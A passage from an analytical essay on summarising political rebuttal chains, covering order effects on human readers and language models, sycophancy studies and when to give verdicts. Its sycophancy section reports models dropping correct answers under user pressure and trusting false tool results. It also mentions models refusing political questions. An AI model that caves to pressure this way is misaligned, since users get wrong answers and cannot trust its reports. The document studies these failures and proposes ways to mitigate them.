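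Nyhan and colleagues always put the denial after the fact-check, so their experiment shows what happens when a denial is added, but not how much of the effect comes from putting it last. A version with the denial before the FBI figures would have shown whether the order mattered. No version included a response to Manafort, which an assistant would look for next.

The new-matter rule gives a bare denial one clause. Manafort's remarks included no competing crime figures, yet they seem to have swayed people who supported his candidate. So one clause is enough to report a denial, and it is better placed before the evidence than after it. For example, a summary could say that Jeffries called the charge "an outright lie" and then give his argument about existing law. If the phrase ended the paragraph, it might make readers doubt section 2141 without giving them a reason.

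### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Persuasion researchers have separately studied whether a message should mention the other side. A one-sided message contains only arguments for its own position. A two-sided message also includes objections, and a refutational two-sided message answers them.

During the Second World War, Hovland and colleagues tested one-sided and two-sided messages about the war against Japan. People who already agreed with the message found the one-sided version more convincing, while those who began by disagreeing were more convinced by the version that mentioned both sides.

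Later meta-analyses by Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999), which pooled the results of many experiments, found that two-sided messages persuade better than one-sided ones when they refute the objections they raise. When they only mention the objections, they can persuade less well than one-sided messages. These differences are small on average. Refutation appears to matter most when the objection concerns something the audience considers important.

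The homeopathy experiments had a similar result. In the third, the group that read only the scientific consensus had the most people who changed their minds. Three of the four groups that also read about the favourable studies had significantly fewer people who did. The exception was the group that rated the research between the texts and read the consensus last. Neither text explained what was wrong with each favourable study, so readers had to decide for themselves how much those studies counted.

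An assistant shouldn't treat these experiments as a reason to leave out inconvenient studies or arguments. They measure how well a message persuades people, but a summary of a political dispute has to give each side's best case whether or not it persuades anyone. The useful finding is that reporting an objection without its reply has a different effect from reporting both. This matters when an assistant summarizes a chain of rebuttals, because it chooses where to separate an objection from its reply.

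T5 is the clearest case. The new-matter rule already pairs it with Gelatt's point about refugees and trafficking victims, and this research suggests putting her reply right after T5, before the discussion of emergency care or California.

When evidence can't settle a question, the assistant shouldn't present one side's argument as refuting the other's. Whether a parolee counts as an illegal immigrant, for example, is partly a matter of definition, so the assistant should give both Richwine's reasons and Gelatt's.

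### A summary read in one sitting

The evidence doesn't show that the last word generally sways people who read a short summary straight through. Opposing messages cancelled out when Chong and Druckman showed them together, and order made no difference when Miller and Campbell's participants judged the lawsuit immediately. The homeopathy supporters showed no order effect when they weren't asked the extra questions. In the two experiments that resembled trials or debates, the first speaker did better.

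Whether a summary includes a turn probably matters more than where it puts it. Adding the FBI figures moved Trump supporters by almost a full point on a five-point scale. An assistant that stops at T3 leaves out KFF's explanation, and reordering T1 to T3 can't make up for that. This weakens the objection that ending on the newest reply gives its speaker an unfair advantage. The stronger objection to a last-rebuttal policy is that the summary may leave out older replies that the newest one never answered.

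The opening of a summary deserves at least as much care as the ending. A chronological summary begins with the Republicans' accusation, and a reader with no prior view may judge everything that follows against that accusation. Beginning with what both sides agree on about existing law and section 2141 gives neither party the first word.

These conclusions can change with the summary's length, because readers of a longer summary are more likely to update their opinion after each paragraph, which gives the last paragraph more influence. The same could happen if the assistant stops after T3 to ask what the user thinks. The user can ask follow-up questions, but the assistant doesn't need to invite a reaction halfway through the dispute.

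### A reader who comes back

For someone who returns over several days, the first answer has begun to fade before the second arrives. The best estimate of how fast comes from eight experiments on fact-checks with 17,629 participants during the 2020 US election. According to *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, which revises the original figures downwards, 48.9% of a fact-check's effect on beliefs remained after one week. After more than two weeks the estimate was 34.3%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include zero. Of the six claims tested that late, only one still showed a clear effect.

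Suppose a user reads about T1 to T4 on October 2 and returns on October 14, after hearing Johnson talk about page 57. The assistant's log correctly marks his statement as a repetition of T3. But if the assistant reports only that statement, the user will have just read T3 again, twelve days after reading KFF's reply. The last message has the most influence under those conditions. The assistant can use the new-matter rule to identify what is new to the dispute, but not what the user still remembers, so its October 14 answer should state T3 and T4 together again.

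In most of these experiments, though, participants read whatever the researchers gave them. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let people choose their own information in an experiment on health care policy that ran over time. The results differed sharply from those of earlier studies. People held on to the view they had formed from the first message and tended to reject later ones. People who ask a chatbot about a dispute have also chosen to look for information, and those with strong party loyalties may resemble this group more than the people who rated verbs.

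The assistant can't know whether a returning user has forgotten the first answer or become attached to it. Putting the main argument and its reply side by side each time helps either way, because it reminds users who have forgotten and shows those who are attached to the answer something they may have avoided elsewhere.

When an assistant's earlier answer has become incomplete, it should tell the user what has changed. On the morning of October 1, an assistant could reasonably have reported only T1 and T2. When the user returns, the assistant should say explicitly that Republicans have since pointed to a provision in the bill, and then give KFF's response to it. If it just gives a longer summary, the user may read it as the same account with more detail and keep the conclusion they drew from the first.

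## How the order of arguments sways language models

The order of arguments in a dispute can affect the model that summarises it as well as the people who read the summary. A model that reads a finished exchange may neglect some turns because of their position. When a user supplies the next rebuttal in a conversation, the model may accept it because it came last and came from the user.

### Speeches lost from the middle

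Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, each with about 25 speeches. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small version of Google's Gemma 3.

Common measures compare a whole summary with the whole source and can miss serious errors. In the researchers' invented example, John is in favour of buying doughnuts and Paul is against it. Swapping their opinions lowers a standard score for similarity of meaning only from 0.79 to 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase scores 0.62.

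The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3, read only the summary and extracted what the summary attributed to each speaker. A program then compared the extract with the original speech. Speakers left out of the summary scored close to zero, so the measure covers both inclusion and accuracy. Three experts checked Qwen3's extracts for 30 speakers and judged them correct 96% of the time.

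The table gives the typical score for the first, middle and last speech in a debate, calculated from the researchers' published statistical model. "One pass" means the language model read and summarised the whole debate at once.

| Model | One pass: first, middle, last | In stages: first, middle, last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
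| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

In one pass, the Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 did better with the last ones. All four did worst with speakers in the middle, many of whom Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out. GPT-5's scores instead fell slightly from the first speech to the last, with no dip in the middle.

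The middle turn of the shutdown dispute is T3, where Johnson points to section 2141. Its five short turns are much easier to summarise than 25 speeches, but the full interviews, memos and fact checks behind them may give an assistant just as much text to read.

The researchers also tried telling the models, "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary." This made no significant difference to the order bias in any model, and it lowered GPT-5's scores generally, from about 0.42 to 0.28 for a speech in the middle. They didn't test why, but a likely reason is that the instruction doesn't help the model pick 25 people's arguments out of one long text. If the model makes poor use of the middle of that text, it will still have little to write about the speakers there.

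Working in stages did help. The model first summarised each speech by itself, so that none could get lost in the middle of the debate. These summaries used fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposal. The model then wrote one summary for each heading, covering all the speeches, and combined these into the final version.

The small models needed the stage of grouping by theme. When Phi-4 combined the summaries of the speeches directly, the last speech's score jumped to about 0.55 and the middle one's stayed at 0.08. Phi-4 still had a long list to read and still favoured the end. Where the text is divided may matter too. Cunningham and colleagues note that earlier attempts to summarise in stages often failed, and they suspect that those attempts cut the text at arbitrary points. A dispute can be divided naturally between turns.

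The table also shows that much of the Claude models' improvement in evenness came from representing the first speakers less well. The method did not remove political bias either. Speakers from left-of-centre parties got fuller coverage, especially from the Claude models, mainly because the summaries left out less of what they had said. In Phi-4's summaries, this bias became measurable only after the researchers had reduced the order bias, because before that the model was leaving out too many speakers from every party.

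### Studies that found little or no effect

Other tests of summaries have found smaller effects. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set six times, once for each possible order. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but position explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. Position had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

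This may explain why *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found almost no difference when summaries of political news began with the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article. That comparison relied on shared wording, a measure that hadn't detected the effect in Ma's experiment either. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), GPT-5 mini and a Qwen3 model summarised up to 1,000 public comments, and neither consistently favoured early or late ones. Those comments were separate opinions, so a summary could leave one out without breaking a chain of replies.

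Larger models are also better at finding a fact wherever it appears. For *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and changed that document's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points in English, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model. In their multiple-choice tests, models that reasoned at length before answering showed very little position bias. But a question specifies what to look for, whereas someone summarising a dispute has to decide which points matter.

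Judging who won a debate is a different task, and early models often favoured the last speaker. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side spoke last. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates between four teams and always picked one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the last. *Debatrix* attributes this to the last team being able to attack everyone else's arguments without having its own attacked. The final turn has the same advantage under Dung's rule. An assistant that asks a model who is winning the shutdown dispute after T5 should therefore check whether the answer changes when Gelatt's reply about refugees is included.

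### When several models talk to each other

Some AI systems have several models discuss a question before giving an answer. An assistant could do this for a political dispute by having one model argue each side. The order in which the models speak then affects both what the later ones say and how a reader weighs it.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one strong model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. The three took turns for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority answer became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions. To measure influence, they counted how often the group chose the strong model's answer on questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when answering alone.

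The strong model prevailed 79.8% of the time when it went first and 58.8% when it went last. The group's accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%, and in both cases was higher than the 62.3% that the strong models scored alone.

When the strong model spoke last, it had to disagree with two others that had usually already settled on an answer. Instructing it to be less agreeable restored 9.6 points of its influence and 1.6 points of accuracy. The same instruction would be risky in a political debate, where nobody knows in advance which model should have more influence.

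Which agent spoke first also mattered in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), in which a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated in all six orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, every agent's early statements leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly gone by the closing remarks, so a system that stopped after one round to save money would keep the bias.

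Models can also favour what comes later. Xu and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Zhang and others, in which models read views that other models had written independently, and the views placed later had more influence. Whether earlier or later arguments have more influence seems to depend on the task and the model, much as it depends on timing for human readers, so developers need to test their own assistants.

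### When the user supplies the rebuttal

In conversation, the newest argument often comes from the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with its user sycophancy. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much of this tendency comes from how the argument is presented.

Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, logic, medicine and other subjects, and explained their reasoning. For each model, the researchers selected questions that another model had answered differently, so that the original answer was right about half the time. In one test, the user replied to the original answer with the other model's answer and reasoning. In a second test, the model saw both answers together, with their reasoning, and had to pick the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model chose the opposing answer.

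| Model | As a user's follow-up | Side by side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the argument more often when it came from a user, although the differences for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini were small enough to be chance. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its correct answers when the wrong argument came as a follow-up and 43% when the two appeared side by side.

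Detailed reasoning made a wrong answer more persuasive. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 16% of the time when the user gave only the wrong answer, 34% when the user added part of an argument for it, and 45% when the user gave the whole argument. But they switched most often, 76% of the time, when the user gave no reasoning and wrote "The answer should be C", where C was the wrong option. They may have taken this as an instruction rather than found it convincing.

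More detail doesn't make an argument more persuasive to every model. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged seven models' correct answers with arguments for a wrong answer. The arguments were one to ten sentences long and gave no sign that a user disagreed. On average, the models abandoned about the same share of answers at every length. Two small Qwen3.5 models changed their answers more often when the argument was longer, while GPT-5.1 did so slightly less often. Even the shortest argument gave a reason, so these results don't contradict the gap that Kim and Khashabi found between giving some reasoning and giving none.

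The differences between models were much larger. The share of correct answers they abandoned ranged from 17.5% for the largest Qwen3.5 model to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling a model that it had written the opposing argument in an earlier session raised the average share by 7 points. Leaving out who wrote each argument is therefore safer when asking a model to compare them.

### Corrections and capitulations

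The tendency persists in some newer models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 resisted bad suggestions partly by resisting suggestions in general. Half of the suggestions were right, because the researchers had included questions that the model initially got wrong. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

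Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat whatever they are shown as evidence and give a user's unsupported opinion too much weight. A desire to please explains little of this, since the models gave in to the user about as often when told that the user would never see the answer, and they tended to side with a trustworthy source when it disagreed with the user. False answers presented as the official result of a lookup tool were especially persuasive, and most models were persuaded nearly as easily when the user merely reported such a result. If a user writes "I checked the bill and it covers illegal immigrants", the assistant needs to check the bill too.

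A raw count of changed answers includes both cases where a model corrects a wrong answer and cases where it abandons a correct one under pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection to isolate the objection's effect. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently. Under the same pressure, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually showed no new calculation.

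The wording of an objection also affects how often a model changes its answer. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 22 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Which of the two models appears more easily swayed therefore depends on which objection a test uses.

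Models were also much easier to sway on questions they were unsure about. Sonnet 5's answers shifted by 92 points on the ten moral questions where its earlier answers had been most divided, compared with about 25 points across all the questions. Whether a parolee counts as an illegal immigrant may be that sort of question for many models. If so, a user who insists on one definition could get a confident answer.

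Asking a model to reason before it answers helps only partly. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning usually made six older models less likely to adopt a view suggested in the question. When the models still adopted that view on a question with no correct answer, some wrote reasoning that ignored the arguments against it. A well-reasoned reply therefore doesn't prove that the model weighed both sides.

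Training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at accepting evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers when users pushed back. On a set of fact-checking questions, the trained model gave in 33 points less often, but it was also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence. Even before this training, all four of the small models they tested were less likely to correct themselves when the evidence came as the user's own claim than when it came as a reference note. A model that defers too much to a user's opinion can therefore still give too little weight to the user's evidence.

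The problem starts before the final stage of training, in which people's preferences guide the model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage and found that at least 92% of the sycophancy they measured after preference training was there before it. Developers may eventually fix this with better training data. In the meantime, an assistant can change how it presents the arguments to the model.

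### Three procedures and their costs

The assistant can summarise each turn separately before combining them, so that none get lost. For the shutdown dispute, it would write five short summaries, group the points under the map's three questions (about existing law, the bill and the word "illegal"), and then write the answer. This takes nine steps instead of one, so it costs more and takes longer.

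Summarizing each turn separately can also break the links between turns. Johnson's remark about page 57 makes little sense without Jeffries' denial, so each summary should include the statement that the turn answers, which the log already records. When a leading model summarizes a dispute with a few short turns, one pass is probably good enough, as long as the assistant checks the draft against the log.

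The assistant can check for order effects by summarizing the same material in several orders and comparing the drafts. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), in which models debate whether a news story is false, ran a similar test by swapping the speaking order and the names of the two sides on 200 stories. It counted a change of five points or less on a 35-point scale as strong consistency.

Five turns have 120 possible orders, which is too many to try for each question. Running the turns in their original order and then in reverse leaves T3 in the middle both times, so a third run could start with T3. Each turn should keep its date and the name of the turn it answers, so that the model can follow the exchange in any order. If a point appears in only one draft, the assistant should check the log to decide whether it belongs, since either draft could be wrong. Three runs cost about three times as much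 as one, and they won't reveal a bias that is the same in every order, such as the fuller coverage of left-of-centre parties.

When several models discuss a question, each should write its own answer before reading the others'. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, only the first model to respond answered independently.

When a user offers a rebuttal, Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and asking the model to evaluate both arguments together. Averaged over their eight models, this produced the largest gap between wrong answers corrected and right answers lost, at 24.6 points, compared with 21.1 when the user sent the full argument as a follow-up. The gain is modest, and GPT-4o mini was more easily misled when the arguments were presented side by side. Even GPT-4.1 lost 13% of its correct answers in the side-by-side comparison. A new session also adds a delay and loses the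 earlier conversation, so the assistant has to restate anything the user referred to as "it" or "that".

### A user who sends T3

Suppose that on the morning of October 1, an assistant uses T1 and T2 to answer a question about the Republicans' accusation, and concludes that the accusation is false because federal law bars the coverage. That afternoon, the user replies that section 2141 on page 57 of the Democrats' bill would repeal the limits on immigrants' health care, so the Democrats are lying.

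If the assistant repeats Jeffries' point about existing law, it ignores a real provision. If it instead agrees that the Democrats are lying, its account now stops at T3, and the user gets another incomplete answer.

To judge the two arguments as if both had just arrived, the assistant opens a new session and asks the model the mapping stage's neutral question about which immigrants stood to gain. Argument A is that existing law bars undocumented immigrants from the main programmes and that Democrats haven't proposed changing this. Argument B is that section 2141 would repeal the July law's limits on eligibility. The assistant also provides the text of both laws and the bill, but doesn't say which argument came from the user or which side either one helps. It leaves out the accusation of lying because that is a conclusion about the Democrats' honesty and gives no information about the bill.

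The models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment had to choose one answer. An assistant summarizing a dispute also needs to be able to conclude that both arguments are partly right. It should then repeat the comparison with the arguments in the opposite order.

An assistant that compared the two arguments carefully would find that A is right about existing law and B is right that the bill would repeal the limits. Neither argument establishes whom those limits affect, so the assistant would know to search for that next. By that afternoon, it could have found an early version of T4 in Tapper's interview with Jeffries.

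The assistant can now tell the user that section 2141 is real and that its first answer should have mentioned it. It can also add T4's point that the eligibility limits affect only lawfully present immigrants, and mention the separate change to emergency-care payments. The answer has changed without adopting the user's conclusion. A raw count would record this as giving way to the user, although the user supplied a relevant fact missing from the first answer.

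If the user had only written "That's wrong, everyone knows they're lying", the assistant would have no second argument to compare with the first. It could still recheck its sources, since Sonnet 4.6 often corrected itself after a challenge that included no argument, but it should change its answer only if the sources support the change.

The user might next reply that parolees shouldn't count as lawfully present (T5). The assistant can use a side-by-side comparison to check the facts in that argument, such as what status parolees held, but not to choose the definition of an illegal immigrant. If the side the model picks depends on whether T4 or T5 comes first, the assistant should report both definitions and the reasons for them.

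## Deciding when to give a verdict

A summary can include the right replies in a sensible order and still leave the reader unsure who is right. The assistant then has to decide whether to give a verdict, that is, to say in its own voice that a disputed claim is true, false or unsupported.

A summary can't avoid this decision by choosing a different depth or order. If it reports only that Vance says Democrats want to fund illegal immigrants' health care and that Jeffries says federal law forbids it, many readers will conclude that the law is unclear, even though anyone can look it up. Adding T3, T4 and T5 without comment makes this worse, because the law then looks like one of several open questions when both sides agree on what it forbids. Word choices also imply a judgement. "Johnson pointed out" suggests that he was right, and "Johnson claimed" suggests that he may not have been.

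*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable, and proposes ways to approximate it. When an assistant summarizes a chain of rebuttals without giving a verdict, a good start is to explain why. The assistant may not have checked the claim, the evidence may not be public, or no evidence could settle it. Readers can't tell which reason applies unless the assistant says so.

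### Five kinds of disputed statement

Matters of record are statements that a document, recording or official count can settle, such as what a law requires or what a politician said. The assistant can call these "true" or "false" only if it has opened the record itself. If the record exists but outsiders can't see it, the assistant should call the statement "unverified", as with the White House's figure for the savings from California, which rests on internal data.

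An assistant can't yet judge a forecast true or false, but it can confirm that the Congressional Budget Office published its estimate of how many people the July law will leave uninsured, explain the assumptions behind it and compare it with others. It can also correct a speaker who turns "is expected to" into "will". Some predicted changes become established facts while people are still arguing about them, as the Medicaid limits did when they took effect in October 2026.

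Causal claims include claims about motive, such as why Democrats refused to pass the Republican funding bill. An assistant can say how strong the evidence for a motive is, and sometimes that there is none, but it will rarely find a document that settles the question. Some causal claims also imply blame. Either party could have ended the shutdown by accepting the other's terms, so calling one party the cause is partly a judgement that it should have conceded.

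When a dispute is about a definition, the assistant can check whether the law defines the term, whether the speaker uses it consistently, and what follows under each meaning. It can then give a true conditional answer without choosing a definition, such as "If you count parolees as illegal immigrants, the bill would have restored coverage for some illegal immigrants."

The last kind of dispute is about values. Whether taxpayers should fund refugees' health care, for example, depends on what people think a country owes to newcomers. An assistant can check the facts each side relies on, but it shouldn't say which side is right.

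### The questions inside T1 to T5

The five turns contain all of these kinds, often in the same sentence.

| Question | Turn | Kind | What the assistant can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did existing law bar undocumented immigrants from the main programmes? | T2 | Record | Yes |
| Would section 2141 have undone the July law's limits? | T3 | Record | Yes |
| Would that have made people with no legal status eligible for full Medicaid? | T1, T4 | Record | No |
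| Would federal payments for emergency care have risen? | T3, T4 | Record | Yes, in some states |
| Would the repeals have cost $193 billion? | T3 | Forecast | That was the White House's estimate |
| Did Democrats let the government close for this purpose? | T1 | Cause | The available evidence points to other aims |
| Do parolees count as illegal immigrants? | T5 | Definition | It depends on the definition; give both |
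| Should the government pay for this coverage? | Behind all five | Value | No verdict |

A single "true" or "false" verdict on T1 would leave out most of this. PolitiFact's "False" is right about eligibility, but a reader could take it to mean that no federal money pays for illegal immigrants' care, although emergency Medicaid pays for some of it.

Vance's figure of "hundreds of billions of dollars" is easier to judge. The White House's own table came to $193 billion. Under the usual legal definition, only the $63 billion for emergency care and the California loophole, about a third of the total, could have gone to people without legal status. Vance's broader definition would raise that share, but even the full total is less than the $200 billion that "hundreds of billions" implies. The assistant can therefore call the figure exaggerated without deciding who counts as an illegal immigrant.

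The claim about motive needs more caution. The $193 billion is about 13% of the $1.5 trillion cost of the Democrats' bill, and lawfully present immigrants are 14% of the people expected to lose insurance under the July law. These shares suggest that immigrants' coverage wasn't the main aim, but a party can still refuse to give up a small item. Schumer's offer on November 7 is better evidence. He proposed reopening the government in return for a one-year extension of the expiring insurance subsidies, without requiring Republicans to repeal the July law's limits on immigrants. But the offer came more than five weeks into the shutdown, and Democrats may have wanted more in September. An assistant could fairly say that the evidence doesn't support the Republicans' account of the motive, but calling that account false would be too strong.

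T5 combines a definition with a legal claim. Vance's argument depends on the Biden administration having granted parole improperly. In March 2023 a federal judge in Florida ruled that one of the administration's parole policies was unlawful. A year later, a judge in Texas dismissed a challenge to a different parole programme without deciding whether it was lawful, because the states suing hadn't shown that it harmed them. An assistant should therefore name the programme before saying whether parole was lawful. Even a ruling against every programme wouldn't show that refugees or trafficking survivors were illegal immigrants.

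### The case for settling factual disputes

Critics of political journalism have long complained about "he said, she said" reporting. In 2009, Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, described it as a formula in which reporters present two clashing claims, don't try to find out which is true though they could, and leave readers with no way to choose. Rosen argued that this protects reporters from accusations of bias at readers' expense.

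The result is often false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. The best-known study of it, *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, 2004), examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although climate scientists had largely rejected the second.

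False balance can mislead people even when they have the correct numbers. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with each of several statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those participants distinguished less clearly between statements on which nearly all the economists agreed and statements on which the panel was split. A summary of the shutdown dispute that quotes one Republican and one Democrat on what existing law allows could have the same effect, even if it also cites the law.

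Raymond Pingree, a communication researcher, tested whether unresolved disputes affect readers' confidence that they can find the truth. In his 2011 study, college students read an invented news story in which politicians disagreed about facts concerning a health care bill. In some versions the reporter only quoted both sides, and in others the reporter also said what the facts were. Students who read the unresolved versions were less confident in their ability to work out the truth about politics. In a 2014 study with Dominique Brossard and Douglas McLeod, Pingree found that settling the dispute also made readers' factual beliefs more accurate and raised their opinion of the story's quality.

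These findings give limited support for giving verdicts. Pingree measured how confident readers felt, and a wrong verdict might raise that confidence as much as a right one. The 2011 study also used invented stories, so readers had no earlier coverage to defend. When Nyhan and colleagues tested a claim Donald Trump had actually made, a fact-check made his supporters' beliefs more accurate, but they rated the article as less fair. Some users will probably trust an assistant less if it settles a dispute.

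### The case for restraint

When a newspaper gets a verdict wrong, its rivals and readers can see the mistake and complain, but an assistant gives its verdict in private conversations. It may give that verdict to a very large number of people, most of whom won't open the sources. If the model misreads section 2141, it may do so in much the same way each time. Nobody outside the company can count how many people received the error, and the company has no easy way to send them all a correction.

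Errors could also favour one side. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, seven chatbots were given two political quizzes, and the mainstream ones that answered mostly leaned left. Opinion quizzes are a poor guide to how a model interprets a bill, but OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also reported moderate bias in the company's own models when prompts were emotionally charged, as prompts about an ongoing dispute often are.

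The owner of an assistant can influence its verdicts too. Brookings reports that in July 2025 an X user asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the version released the next day named low birth rates instead. Answering the question requires a value judgement, so neither answer could be correct in the way that a statement about the law can be, which made it easy to replace one with the other. If Musk had changed an answer about what section 2141 says, users could have checked the new answer against the bill.

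Professional fact-checkers sometimes disagree, especially about claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. A 2023 study by Sian Lee and colleagues found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. After adjusting for minor differences between the two rating scales, the study found only one pair of conflicting verdicts. Chloe Lim's 2018 comparison of PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker found much less agreement on statements in the middle of the scale, such as "half true", than on clear truths and falsehoods. The shutdown dispute fits this pattern. PolitiFact rated Vance's statement false, Fleisher thought the answer depended on the meaning of "illegal aliens", and the Washington Examiner criticised the fact-checkers, but all of them accepted that existing law kept people without legal status out of the main programmes.

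Early verdicts can also fail when the evidence changes. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim that the virus behind Covid-19 was made in a laboratory. It withdrew the rating in May 2021, explaining that experts now disputed the question more widely. The claim was about the cause of an event, and the most relevant records were in China, so PolitiFact had a much weaker basis for a verdict than it would have for a claim about the published text of a law.

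Most of these arguments are therefore stronger for questions about causes, definitions and values than for questions about matters of record. The risk of error applies to all these questions, but withholding a verdict carries that risk too. Writing only that "the two parties disagree about whether federal law covers undocumented immigrants" would leave millions of readers as badly informed as a false statement about the law.

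### Narrow verdicts last longer

On the morning of October 1, an assistant with only T1 and T2 could have given the verdicts that existing law bars undocumented immigrants from the main health programmes and that the Republican accusation is false. Both would have looked reasonable. The first was still correct after T5, but T3 weakened the second, because the assistant had checked existing law without yet reading the Democrats' bill.

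An assistant should therefore judge the narrowest statement that its evidence covers. This also makes its verdicts less likely to reverse whenever someone replies. Under Dung's rule, each new turn in the chain flips the status of T1 as a whole, but none of the later turns affects what the law said on October 1.

Before giving a verdict, the assistant should look for the newest reply that addresses the exact statement being judged. If the reply disputes the record, for example by citing a different section of the law, the assistant needs to read that section. If the reply accepts the record but disputes what it proves, the verdict can stand, and the assistant can report the new argument separately. T3 accepts the record behind Jeffries' point about existing law but disputes what it proves.

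Judging statements is also safer than judging speakers. When Jeffries called the accusation "an outright lie", he was claiming that Republicans knew it was false. An assistant can say that Vance's figure is exaggerated without saying whether he believed it. Likewise, if a user concludes from section 2141 that Democrats were lying, the assistant can assess what Democrats said without saying whether they believed it.

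Some developers have instead trained their models to decline political questions. In the Brookings test, Google's Gemini consistently refused to answer the quizzes, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Refusing makes sense when a quiz asks a chatbot for its political preferences. But if models also refused questions about a bill, someone asking what section 2141 does would get no answer, even though a librarian could settle the question in minutes.

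### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, tells the assistant to take an objective point of view by default. The assistant should answer directly on well-established facts, describe the significant views where people disagree, and avoid artificial balance where the evidence strongly favours one position. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules from early 2025 and places objectivity at the "user level", so a user can ask for something else, such as the best case for the Republicans.

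The company issued a new version on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganises the guidance around five values, including honesty and support for human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it "philosophically and practically similar" to the old version. He quotes a passage from the new Spec under which the model should consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences", but should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision. The passage is about carrying out requests, but it also suits political disputes well. If a user has read only T3, it would support telling them about KFF's reply and letting them decide what to think of the Democrats.

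At T2, the 2025 wording requires a plain statement that existing law bars the coverage. At T5, it requires a fair description of both definitions. It also allows a summary to say that the evidence is against extending Vance's argument to refugees, because even the government's estimates of the unauthorised population don't support that. The rules on objectivity don't cover how many replies to include.

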